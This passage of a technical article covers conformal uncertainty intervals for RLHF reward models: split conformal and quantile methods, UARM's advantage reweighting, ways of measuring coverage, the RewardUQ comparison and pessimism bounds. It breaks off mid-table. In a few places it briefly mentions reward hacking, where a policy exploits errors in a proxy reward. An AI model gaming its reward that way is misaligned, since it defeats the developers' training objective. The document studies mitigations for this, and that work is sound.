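3. Sort the errors and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
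4. For a new response, output the score plus or minus $\hat q$.

Suppose the nine errors in a small calibration set are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.8. For an 80% interval, $k = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, so $\hat q = 1.1$. A new response with a score of 5.2 gets an interval from 4.1 to 6.3. A 90% interval uses the ninth error and runs from 3.4 to 7.0. A 95% interval would need a tenth error, which doesn't exist, so it is infinitely wide.

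The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the $n$ calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Let $S_1, \dots, S_n$ be the calibration errors and $S_{n+1}$ the unknown error on the new response. Because the reward model was trained on separate data, these $n+1$ errors are also exchangeable. If no two are equal, $S_{n+1}$ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$.

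If $S_{n+1} \le \hat q$, at most $k-1$ calibration errors are smaller than $S_{n+1}$, so its rank is at most $k$. If $S_{n+1} > \hat q$, at least $k$ calibration errors are smaller, so its rank is at least $k+1$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{P}(S_{n+1} \le \hat q) = \mathbb{P}(\text{rank} \le k) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

In the example, this is exactly 8/10. Rounding up adds less than one to $k$, so coverage is also below $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$. *C-GRPO* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds to decide how many responses to sample for each prompt, relies on essentially these two bounds. If errors can be equal, the lower bound still holds but the upper bound may not.

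The proof makes no assumption about the reward model's accuracy. A poor model has large calibration errors, so its intervals are wide. Because the calibration labels are recorded ratings, the guarantee applies to the next rating, not the mean rating. Comparison data contain no recorded rewards, so these errors cannot be computed from them. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) therefore calibrates its sets for relative rewards under an explicit model of how people choose, such as Bradley-Terry.

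Exchangeability is plausible if the new response comes from the same policy, prompts and annotators as the calibration set. Training the policy breaks exchangeability, and weighted and adaptive conformal methods try to correct for that. Sampling many responses per prompt also breaks it, even before any training. In *Range-GRPO*, a method for training policies on reward intervals, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) calibrated one reward model on 7,280 responses, 140 for each of 52 prompts. Responses to the same prompt tend to have similar errors, so for a new prompt the calibration set may provide closer to 52 independent cases than 7,280.

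The guarantee is also only marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all responses. If 80% of responses are easy to score and 20% are hard, intervals of a single width could have 98% coverage on the easy ones and 58% on the hard ones, which averages to 90%.

### Conformalized quantile regression

Conformalized quantile regression (CQR), introduced by Romano, Patterson and Candès in 2019, lets the width vary between responses. It starts with a predicted lower quantile $\hat q_{\text{lo}}$ and upper quantile $\hat q_{\text{hi}}$ and computes for each calibration case

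$$E_i = \max\big(\hat q_{\text{lo}}(x_i,y_i) - r_i,\; r_i - \hat q_{\text{hi}}(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

$E_i$ is positive if the rating lies outside the predicted interval and negative if it lies inside. A rating of 6.5 with an interval from 4 to 6 gives $E_i = 0.5$, and a rating of 5 with an interval from 3 to 7 gives $E_i = -2$. The final interval is $[\hat q_{\text{lo}} - Q,\ \hat q_{\text{hi}} + Q]$, where $Q$ is the $k$-th smallest $E_i$. The same rank argument applies. If the original intervals were too wide, $Q$ is negative and every interval shrinks.

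CQR adds the same $Q$ to both ends of every interval, so interval widths differ between responses only because the predicted quantiles differ. If those quantiles are wrong for some kind of response, a shared correction can't fix them.

### UARM's quantile bins

Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling (UARM), by Pan and colleagues, adds a small network on top of an existing reward model. The network outputs $K+1$ quantiles, at levels $0, 1/K, 2/K, \dots, 1$, and GRPO uses the median as the score. The quantiles divide the rating scale into $K$ bins, each with about $1/K$ of the predicted probability. UARM calibrates the number of bins in the interval instead of adding a fixed amount to the interval's ends. Pan and colleagues reserve a fifth of the training data for this calibration.

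Take $K = 4$ and a response with quantiles of 3.0, 4.4, 4.9, 5.3 and 7.0. The narrowest bin runs from 4.9 to 5.3. The shortest run of two neighbouring bins is 4.4 to 5.3, the shortest run of three is 3.0 to 5.3, and all four together span 3.0 to 7.0. Call the shortest run of $m$ bins $J_m(x)$, where $x$ now stands for the prompt and response together. The conformity score of a recorded rating $r$ is

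$$s(x,r) = \min\{m : r \in J_m(x)\}.$$

Here a rating of 5 scores 1, a rating of 4 scores 3 and a rating of 6 scores 4. The threshold $\hat m$ is the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest score in the calibration set, and every new response gets the interval $J_{\hat m}(x)$. The number of bins is the same for every response, but the bins are wider where the predicted ratings are more spread out.

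The calibration is coarse because $\hat m$ is a whole number. Lee and colleagues reimplemented UARM with eleven quantiles, which make ten bins. If those quantiles were perfectly accurate, nine bins would contain exactly 90% of ratings. Whether a 90% interval used nine bins or ten would then depend on chance variation in the calibration set, however large the set was. Ten bins reach from the lowest quantile to the highest, and the pinball loss doesn't determine a unique value for either. At $\tau = 0$, the loss penalizes only estimates above the rating, so any sufficiently low estimate has zero loss.

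Pan and colleagues prove marginal coverage by using the rank argument to show that $s(X,R) \le \hat m$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof also needs this inequality to imply that $J_{\hat m}$ contains the rating, which is true only if the runs are nested, meaning that each $J_m$ lies inside $J_{m+1}$. They list only exchangeability as a condition of the theorem, but the nesting comes from a separate assumption that the reward distribution has a single peak.

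That assumption can fail when annotators are divided. Suppose the bins, from lowest to highest, have widths of 0.3, 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The narrowest bin is at the bottom, but the shortest run of two is at the top. A rating in the bottom bin scores 1, yet the interval misses it if $\hat m = 2$, so coverage can fall below the nominal level even when the data are exchangeable. Raising the rating's score to the smallest $m$ for which the selected run of $m$ bins and every longer selected run contain it fixes this. Ratings outside all the bins also need a rule, such as a score of $K+1$ paired with an infinite interval.

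The second theorem concerns conditional coverage: as the calibration set grows, the interval's coverage for almost every individual response should be at least $1-\alpha$ minus an error that shrinks to zero. This requires independent cases from one distribution, a single peak, and predicted quantiles that converge to the true ones. The last assumption matters most, because if the quantiles are right for every response, any run of $m$ bins contains each response's rating with probability $m/K$, which leaves calibration little to correct. The theorem gives no reason to expect conditional coverage from a reward model whose quantiles are wrong for some kinds of response.

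### From width to GRPO advantage

GRPO updates the policy in proportion to each response's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. Pan and colleagues show how this can favor a worse response, using four responses to a request for a brief and practical tip. The first response is short and useful and scores 8.0. The fourth is long, full of bold text and buzzwords, and scores 20.0. The group mean is 9.0 and the standard deviation is about 6.6, so the useful response gets an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one gets +1.66.

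UARM treats the interval's full width $W_i$ as measurement noise. With $z$ the normal quantile for the nominal level (1.645 for 90%), it computes

$$v_i = \Big(\frac{W_i}{z}\Big)^2, \qquad V = \max(0,\ \sigma^2 - \bar v) + \zeta, \qquad \tilde A_i = \frac{V}{V + v_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sqrt{V}},$$

where $v_i$ is the noise variance, $\bar v$ is its average over the group, $V$ estimates the signal variance (the variance of the true rewards) and $\zeta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first factor in $\tilde A_i$ is close to 1 for a narrow interval and close to 0 for a very wide one.

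The conversion from interval width to noise overstates the standard deviation by a factor of two. A 90% interval for a normal variable extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so its full width is 3.29 standard deviations. Dividing the full width by 1.645 therefore makes the noise variance four times too large. The formula should divide half the width by 1.645.

The choice between half-width and full width matters because the noise enters the calculation twice. Suppose the padded response has an interval of width 30 and the other three have widths of 4. With the half-width, the padded response's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.49, as intended. With the full width, the average noise variance is about 88, twice the group's variance of 44, so the estimated signal variance is just $\zeta$. Lee and colleagues set $\zeta$ to $10^{-6}$, which makes all four advantages about 0.001 or smaller,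 so the policy learns almost nothing from the prompt. Using the full width has the same effect whenever the correctly computed noise variance averages more than a quarter of the group's variance.

Even with the half-width, the decomposition subtracts too much. The scores $r_i$ are predicted medians, and annotators' disagreement widens the intervals without adding noise to these scores. If the medians were exactly right, all the variance among them would be signal, and UARM would still subtract the variance from annotators' disagreement.

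Reweighting with the half-width doesn't help the useful response in this example. Its advantage falls from −0.15 to −0.20 because the formula divides by a smaller standard deviation. As Lee and colleagues point out, UARM multiplies each advantage by a positive number, so it can't correct a wrong sign. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Advantage Sign Robustness*, assume that wrong signs are a common cause of reward hacking, where the policy exploits errors in the proxy reward. If they are right, UARM doesn't remove that cause.

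Lee and colleagues' own method weights each pair of responses instead. With $c_i$ the midpoint of an interval, $h_i$ its half-width and $G$ the group size, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{\lambda}{h_i + h_j + \lambda}\,(c_i - c_j),$$

where $\lambda$ now controls how quickly wide intervals lose influence. If the four scores are midpoints and $\lambda = 4$, the comparison with the padded response has a weight of only 0.19, against 0.5 for the other two comparisons. The useful response's advantage becomes +0.43. The correction still depends on the padded response having a wide interval, which quantile regression doesn't guarantee for an unusual answer.

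### UARM's offline results

The main measure in Pan and colleagues' comparison is R²@50. It is the share of variance in the recorded scores that the predictions explain, computed only on the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals.

| Dataset | Random half | Split conformal | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.378 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
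| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.866 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

Standard split conformal prediction gives every response an interval of the same width, so it cannot rank responses and barely beats selecting a random half. UARM's lead over the best competitor is small on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and the comparison has no error bars. R²@50 also depends on how much the scores in the selected half vary. On UltraFeedback, deep evidential regression had a mean squared error of 0.403 against UARM's 0.383, but its R²@50 was only 0.663 because the scores in its selected half varied less.

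A good ranking doesn't imply correct coverage, since doubling the width of every interval would leave R²@50 unchanged. The June 2026 paper, apparently the only version so far, doesn't report how often its 90% intervals contained the recorded score. Results for CHR, a related method that also builds intervals from a predicted histogram, suggest that this coverage needs checking. In *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), a study of intervals for AI judges' scores, CHR's coverage often missed its 90% target and was below 85% in many of the results. CQR's coverage was at or near 90% in nearly all cases, but its intervals were among the widest.

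The paper doesn't report a policy-training run either. Its abstract claims less reward hacking and better alignment, but its limitations section leaves broader evaluation of online RLHF to future work. Lee and colleagues have since trained policies with UARM as a baseline for their own method. They say they kept the published advantage formula, so their results probably include the doubled noise estimate.

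## Measuring coverage and width on held-out data

Pan and colleagues measured how well interval widths sort responses by reliability. Measuring coverage itself only takes counting. An evaluator takes $m$ held-out responses with reference labels $r_1, \dots, r_m$ and computes the share of intervals that contain their label:

$$\hat C = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{L_i \le r_i \le U_i\}.$$

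If 880 of 1,000 intervals contain the label, the *empirical coverage* is 88%. If the nominal level is 90%, the evaluator has to decide whether the intervals are too narrow or the shortfall is due to chance.

### Sampling error

If the intervals are fixed and the test responses are independent, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution. If the true coverage is $c$, the standard error of $\hat C$ is $\sqrt{c(1-c)/m}$, or 0.95 percentage points for $c = 0.9$ and $m = 1{,}000$.

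Conformal intervals have a second source of error, because their width depends on a random calibration set. If the calibration errors happen to be small, the intervals will be too narrow for every later response. Suppose the errors are independent and have a continuous distribution function $F$. Once the calibration set has fixed the threshold $\hat q$, the coverage on new responses is exactly $F(\hat q)$. Applying $F$ to an error gives a number uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so $F(\hat q)$ is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers. Its distribution is

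$$C = F(\hat q) \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% level, $k = 901$ and the realized coverage follows Beta(901, 100), which has a mean of 90.0% and a standard deviation of 0.95 points. About 95% of calibration sets therefore give a coverage between 88.1% and 91.8%. With 100 calibration cases, the standard deviation is 3 points, and about one set in 18 gives a coverage below 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the conformal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the risk of a bad calibration set lies in its lower tail. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as approximately $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many labels.

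A finite test set adds its binomial error to this:

$$\text{Var}(\hat C) = \text{Var}(C) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[C(1-C)]}{m}.$$

With 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, the two terms are almost equal and the total standard deviation is 1.34 points. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) gives the exact distribution and uses it to recommend calibration sizes.

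The measured coverage of 88% has a 95% confidence interval of 85.8% to 89.9%, so these particular intervals are probably too narrow, and a developer who plans to use them should recalibrate with more data. The result is weak evidence against the conformal method itself, because a method that works perfectly would give coverage this low in 7–8% of experiments. Testing the method requires several calibration sets.

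These figures assume independent test responses. Suppose the 1,000 responses are ten answers to each of 100 prompts, and misses on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the measured coverage is then $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$ times the binomial variance, and the standard error rises from 0.95 to 1.8 points. Bootstrapping whole prompts instead of single responses accounts for this correlation.

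### Coverage and width together

A developer can reach about 90% coverage without a reward model by giving every response the same interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of all ratings in the dataset. This interval is a good baseline because a reward model whose 90% intervals are no narrower on average has added little.

In practice, intervals can have high coverage but be too wide to be useful. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) describes conformal intervals for the difference between groups in 100 new cohorts. The intervals contained the actual difference in 98 cohorts, but they were about 0.94 wide, which is large compared with the differences themselves, so they hardly helped to tell whether a difference was close to zero.

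Two reward models with the same coverage are easy to compare by average width. When one has 87% coverage and narrow intervals and the other has 91% and wide ones, the evaluator needs an exchange rate between misses and width. The *interval score*, which Winkler proposed in 1972, supplies one:

$$S(L,U,r) = (U-L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,L-r) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,r-U).$$

Lower scores are better. For 90% intervals, $2/\alpha = 20$, so a rating outside the interval adds 20 times its distance from the nearest endpoint to the score. An interval from 4.1 to 6.3 scores 2.2 if the rating is 5. If the rating is 6.5, the miss of 0.2 adds 4 and the score is 6.2.

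Suppose three reward models each score ten responses. The first has intervals of width 2.0 and misses one rating by 0.5, so its average interval score is $2.0 + 20 \times 0.5/10 = 3.0$. The second has intervals of width 3.4 that contain every rating, for an average of 3.4. The third has intervals of width 1.2 and misses three ratings by 0.5 each, for an average of 4.2. The first model has the lowest, and therefore best, average, although the second has higher coverage and the third has narrower intervals.

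The factor $2/\alpha$ makes the score *proper*, meaning forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting what they actually believe. Gneiting and Raftery derived the score in 2007 from a more general proper score for quantiles. It equals $2/\alpha$ times the sum of the pinball losses of the two endpoints, so a model trained by quantile regression has already minimized it on its training data.

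It is less clear whether the score suits intervals for a mean rating or a preference probability, because the target is then a fixed quantity rather than the next observation. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) applies it to such intervals. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) objects that this treats the fixed mean as if it were random. The objection matters less when a reward model's intervals represent its uncertainty about many different responses, and it doesn't apply to intervals for single ratings.

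*Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) computes the score only for finite intervals and reports the share of infinite ones alongside it. Readers need both numbers because a method's score could improve if it assigns infinite intervals to its hardest cases.

### Where the misses fall

Suppose a reward model's 90% intervals contain the rating for 900 of 1,000 test responses. Suppose also that 70 of the 100 misses are among the 100 responses with the highest predicted rewards. Coverage is then 30% in the top tenth and 96.7% elsewhere, though the overall figure is still 90%. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both favour responses with high predicted rewards, which is where this model's intervals are least reliable.

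Noise alone can produce a milder version of this. If the true rewards and the reward model's errors are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, intervals of ± 1.645 around the score have 90% coverage overall but only about 70% in the top tenth of scores, because large positive errors put many of those responses there. A model that has learned to shrink its predictions towards the average by the right amount doesn't have this problem on held-out data.

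The simplest check is to sort the test responses by predicted reward, divide them into tenths and compute coverage in each. Responses can also be grouped by kind of prompt, language or length. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) recommends hundreds of cases per group for a precision of about one percentage point, though at 90% coverage a standard error of one point requires 900 cases. With 100 cases the standard error is 3 points, which is small enough to detect that coverage has fallen to 30% but not to 85%. Looking for the worst group also exaggerates how far coverage falls short. Among 20 groups of 100 responses that all have a true coverage of 90%, the worst will typically show about 84%.

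Sorting by width tests whether narrow intervals deserve more trust. If the narrowest tenth has 75% coverage and the widest tenth has 99%, a training method that gives more weight to narrow intervals, such as UARM, gives the most weight to the intervals that miss most often. This check doesn't work for standard split conformal intervals because they all have the same width.

The direction of the misses matters too. The reward model overestimated a response if the rating is below $L$ and underestimated it if the rating is above $U$. *One-sided coverage* is the share of responses for which one chosen bound holds. Users of 90% intervals usually expect about 5% of responses to miss on each side. In the example, suppose all 70 misses in the top tenth are overestimates and the other 30 are split equally between overestimates and underestimates. The lower bound then holds for 91.5% of responses overall,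 instead of 95%, and for 30% of the top tenth. The upper bound holds for 98.5% of responses overall.

Pessimism uses only the lower bound, so its coverage is the relevant one here. A developer can calibrate this bound directly by running split conformal prediction on the signed error $\hat r - r$ instead of the absolute error. With 1,000 calibration cases and a nominal level of 95%, the bound is the score minus the 951st smallest signed error.

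### Finding failures without choosing groups

Group tests reveal only failures that line up with the chosen groups. Worst-slab coverage, from *Knowing what you know* (2020), searches more widely. It represents each input as a feature vector, draws 1,000 random directions, and looks along each for the slice with the lowest coverage, considering only slices that contain a minimum share of the data. The search can also pick slices whose coverage is low by chance, so *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) describes a version that selects the slice on one part of the data and measures its coverage on another.

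Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, turn the search into a prediction problem. They label each test case $Z = 1$ if the interval contains the outcome and $Z = 0$ if it doesn't, and train a classifier $h$ to predict $Z$ from the input. If every kind of input had exactly 90% coverage, no classifier could do better than always predicting 0.9. Their recommended measure, with cross-validation so that no case helps to train the classifier that judges it, is

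$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sgn}\big(h(X_i) - 0.9\big)\,(Z_i - 0.9).$$

The method estimates the average distance between conditional coverage and 90%. In the example above, if a classifier correctly places the top tenth below 90% and everything else above it, the estimate is $0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.067 \approx 0.12$. Half of that comes from intervals that are too narrow and half from intervals that are too wide, and the method can report the two separately.

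Braun and colleagues compared the measures on simulated data with eight features, only the first of which affected how much the outcome varied. They tested constant-width conformal intervals and ideal intervals with exactly 90% coverage for every input, on 1,500 test cases.

| Measure | Constant-width intervals | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-based deviation | 0.091 (true value 0.098) | −0.005 (true value 0) |
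| Average gap over clusters of inputs | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74% | 79% |

Measuring coverage by cluster did not reveal the failure because the clusters were not divided along the one feature related to it. Worst-slab coverage indicated a failure in both cases, but one of these was a false positive.

The classifier's estimate is on average a lower bound, so a value near zero may only mean that the classifier is weak. For example, a classifier that cannot recognize false claims would not reveal that the intervals fail on them. Braun and colleagues tested the estimate on tabular data. For text, they suggest using a strong text classifier or applying a tabular one to embeddings, which are numerical representations of the text.

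### RewardUQ's comparison

None of these tests works on ordinary preference data, where one label per pair cannot show whether an interval for the preference probability was right. *RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, is the most systematic comparison of uncertainty methods on such data, and it relies on other measures. It covers four designs:

- An ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen language model.
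- An ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head.
- Monte Carlo dropout with 20 random masks, applied to a policy fine-tuned by direct preference optimization (DPO). The reward is a multiple of the log density ratio between this policy and the reference policy.
- A Bayesian linear head on a frozen language model, with a Laplace approximation for its uncertainty.

The main accuracy measures depend on whether the intervals of the two responses in a pair overlap. If they don't, the prediction counts as confident. With intervals of 1.2 to 2.8 for the preferred response and 0.2 to 1.0 for the rejected one, the prediction is *confident true*. With the intervals swapped, it would be *confident false*. Let $T_c$ and $F_c$ be the shares of all pairs in these two categories and $W$ the *win rate*, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score. The ranking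 score combines them:

$$\text{RS}_a = \frac{T_c}{W + a(1-W)} - \frac{F_c}{(1-W) + aW}.$$

At $a = 0$, the score is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident, and it no longer depends directly on the win rate. At $a = 1$, it is $T_c - F_c$. The researchers chose $a = 0.2$. With that value, a model with a win rate of 80% scores $0.50/0.84 - 0.04/0.36 \approx 0.48$ if 50% of its predictions are confident and correct and 4% are confident and wrong.

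For calibration they use two measures. *Expected calibration error* concerns the predicted preference probability and ignores the interval. It sorts predictions into bins and averages the absolute gap between the mean prediction and the observed share of wins. If a model predicts 0.8 for 100 pairs and the first response wins 70, that bin contributes a gap of 0.1. *Expected bound calibration error* is the test of binned bounds described earlier, with one sum for the lower bounds and one for the upper bounds:

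$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\max(\bar\ell_b - f_b,\, 0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\max(f_b - \bar u_b,\, 0),$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions are in bin $b$, $f_b$ is the observed share of wins, and $\bar\ell_b$ and $\bar u_b$ are the average bounds. The two sums use separate bins but are equal if the evaluator includes every pair in both orders, because a lower bound for one order is an upper bound for the other.

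Bounds of 0 and 1 make both sums zero on any data, since no share of wins is below 0 or above 1. The bound error therefore cannot stand alone. The researchers pair it with the ranking score, which is zero for such bounds because all the intervals overlap. Intervals of zero width reveal a different weakness:

| Measure | Bounds of 0 and 1 | Zero-width intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the preference probability | 100% | Close to 0% |
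| Expected calibration error | Not affected | Not affected |
| Expected bound calibration error | 0 | At most the expected calibration error |
| Ranking score at a win rate of 80% | 0 | 0.40 |

If a model's intervals have zero width, all its predictions count as confident. Such a model with a win rate of 90% would score 0.62, which beats the 0.48 of the less accurate model with informative intervals. Its bound error is also small if its predicted probabilities are accurate on average. A reward model can therefore do well on both measures even if its intervals almost never contain the true probability.

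The intervals in the comparison also have no nominal coverage level. The researchers set the half-width to two estimated standard deviations for the head ensemble and dropout, and to half of one for the Bayesian head. Under a normal distribution, these would give about 95% and 38% coverage. The Bayesian head also omits the weights in its Laplace approximation, so its half-width is at most a quarter of the proper standard deviation where the data outweigh the prior. This would give at most about 20% coverage if the approximation is otherwise right.

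### Model size, initialization and missing policy runs

The researchers trained on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback with about 62,000 pairs, a Skywork dataset with 77,000 and the Tulu 3 mixture with 273,000. They started from either general Qwen 3 language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which are Qwen 3 models fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. They ran the LoRA ensemble and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because larger ones required too much compute. They chose the settings with the best ranking score on UltraFeedback's validation data among those with a calibration error below 0.05 and a bound error below 0.01. They ran the final test on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs covering chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

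The starting model and its size made more difference than the uncertainty method. The head ensemble and the Bayesian head, which both keep the language model frozen, did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general Qwen 3 model, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which adapt the language model. The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings but fell behind the head ensemble when both trained on UltraFeedback, so the researchers recommend no single method. The Skywork models had already seen about 400 times as many preference pairs as UltraFeedback contains, so initialization alone doesn't explain their advantage.

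Larger models had higher ranking scores, with diminishing returns. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence: as models grew, confident correct predictions increased faster than confident incorrect ones decreased. Small models predicted probabilities close to 0.5 for most pairs and were slightly overconfident on the rest.

Calibration errors stayed below 0.10 and bound errors below 0.04 across configurations. The 0.01 figure given earlier applies only to the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter models that the researchers examined most closely. The head ensemble's bound error jumped when the ensemble used the general 32-billion-parameter model, and the researchers interpreted this jump as a sign of overfitting. The code released with *RewardUQ* returns a reward, a lower bound and an upper bound for every response, so anyone with repeated labels for the same pairs could make the missing coverage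 measurement.

The researchers left out policy training because PPO and DPO runs have many settings of their own, and a better policy might result more from those settings than from better uncertainty estimates. They argue that tests in isolation are more reliable than expensive end-to-end comparisons. But the ranking score alone doesn't show which method would train the best policy. RewardBench's pairs are fixed, so they contain no responses that a policy found by exploiting the reward model under test. The Bayesian head might lose its lead on held-out pairs after policy training, as Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges lost most of theirs.

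## What coverage does and does not imply for the policy

If a reward model's intervals contain the true reward of every possible response, a policy trained on the lower bounds is guaranteed to be close to the best policy. Held-out coverage of 90% is a much weaker condition, and a policy trained on intervals that meet it may be anywhere from useless to optimal.

### The pessimism theorem

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, studied algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything new. Their main theorem covers sequences of decisions, but writing a response can count as a single decision, which makes the result short enough to prove here. Let $V(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy's responses. Suppose the error in the score never exceeds a known amount $\Gamma$:

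$$|\hat r(x,y) - r(x,y)| \le \Gamma(x,y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y.$$

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest average lower bound, $L = \hat r - \Gamma$, and let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest true reward. Then

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Gamma(x,y)].$$

To prove this, add and subtract the average lower bound under each policy:

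$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r-L]}_{\text{best policy's responses}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[L]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[L]}_{\text{optimization}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[L-r]}_{\text{learned policy's responses}}.$$

The optimization term is at most zero because no policy has a higher average lower bound than $\hat\pi$. The term for the learned policy's responses is at most zero if the lower bound holds on those responses. In the term for the best policy's responses, $r - L = (r - \hat r) + \Gamma$, which is at most $2\Gamma$ if the true reward is no higher than the upper bound $\hat r + \Gamma$. The proof therefore uses the lower bound on the learned policy's responses and the upper bound on the best policy's.

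Since $2\Gamma$ is the full width of the interval, the loss is at most the average width on the best policy's responses. If those intervals are ± 0.3, the learned policy's average reward is within 0.6 of the best possible. Intervals on bad responses can be any width, provided they are valid.

The proof also holds with a KL penalty in the objective, because the penalty is known exactly and adds no error. It also holds when any other policy replaces $\pi^*$, including the reference policy. In that case, the learned policy's average reward falls below the reference policy's by at most the average interval width, which a developer can measure on existing responses. The lower bounds must still hold on the learned policy's responses.

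Without the penalty $\Gamma$, the policy maximizes $\hat r$, and the last term becomes the average overestimate on the responses it picks. The expected value of this term would be zero if the policy picked responses independently of the errors. But it picks some responses because their scores are too high. Jin and colleagues call this *spurious correlation*.

Suppose one answer has a true mean rating of 1.0 and ratings from 100 annotators. Fifty other answers each have a true mean rating of 0 and a rating from only one annotator. Each rating has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares three ways of choosing an answer.

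| Choose the answer with the highest | Interval half-width, in standard errors | Chance of choosing a worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | – | Over 99.9% |
| Lower bound, where each interval has 90% coverage | 1.645 | 29% |
| Lower bound, where all 51 intervals hold at once with at least 90% probability | 3.10 | 0.4% |

The theorem assumes intervals of the last kind. The well-rated answer then has an interval of ± 0.31, so the loss is at most 0.62 whenever all the intervals hold. Intervals that are each valid 90% of the time reduce the problem but don't remove it, because at least one of the 50 sparsely rated answers often has a lower bound that is too high.

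A language model can write far more than 51 answers, so widening the intervals one answer at a time cannot make them all hold at once. That requires an assumption that connects the answers. Jin and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in $d$ known features, which gives the same kind of interval as the Laplace approximation. They prove that these intervals hold for all responses at once if the multiplier $\beta$ grows in proportion to $d$, up to a logarithmic factor. For a single decision, standard results for linear regression reduce this to $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for a model with 4,096 features, whereas *RewardUQ* used a multiplier of one half for its Bayesian head.

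Even valid intervals help little if the data contain few responses like the best policy's. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews sharper bounds whose main error term depends on the noise in the outcomes and on how often the data contain the best policy's choices. If the best answer accounts for 1% of 10,000 ratings, only 100 ratings bear on it directly, and the standard error is ten times what it would be if all 10,000 did. Jin and colleagues show that neither pessimism nor any other method can avoid this larger error. In the linear case, no algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee than pessimism, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and decisions.

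### Good coverage with a bad policy, and the reverse

Requiring every interval to hold is stricter than necessary. If some intervals miss, the same proof gives

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U-L] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\max(0,\,r-U)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\max(0,\,L-r)\big].$$

Interval misses do little damage if they are small or occur on responses that neither policy writes. Held-out coverage, however, counts misses regardless of their size, and counts them on the reference policy's responses.

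Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write each of ten responses to a prompt. Nine have a true reward of 1.0 and an interval from 0.5 to 1.5. The tenth has a true reward of 0 and an interval from 2.0 to 3.0. Coverage on the reference policy's responses is 90%. Even a pessimistic policy that maximizes the lower bound writes only the tenth response, because that response has the highest lower bound. Its coverage is then zero, and its average reward is 0, compared with 0.9 for the reference policy.

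A reward model with poor coverage can still produce a good policy if it makes the same error on every response, because a constant shift in reward doesn't affect training. For example, if a model rates every response exactly one point too high, with intervals of ± 0.5, coverage is zero but training still produces the best policy. If it added the extra point only to long answers, that could change which response gets the highest reward.

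Full coverage can also be useless for training. If every interval spans an entire seven-point scale, every response has a lower bound of 1. When that bound is the reward and training includes a KL penalty, the optimal policy is the reference policy.

If all the intervals have the same width, narrowing them has no effect on the policy, and calibrating them can correct their coverage without making the policy more cautious. In standard split conformal prediction, each lower bound is the score minus the same $\hat q$, so the differences between scores don't change. A policy trained on those lower bounds is therefore identical to one trained on the scores, whether the nominal level is 50% or 99%.

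Coverage and average width together don't determine the policy. In this example, two reward models give the same scores, 3.8 for response A and 4.0 for response B, but different intervals:

| Response | True reward | First model's interval | Second model's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
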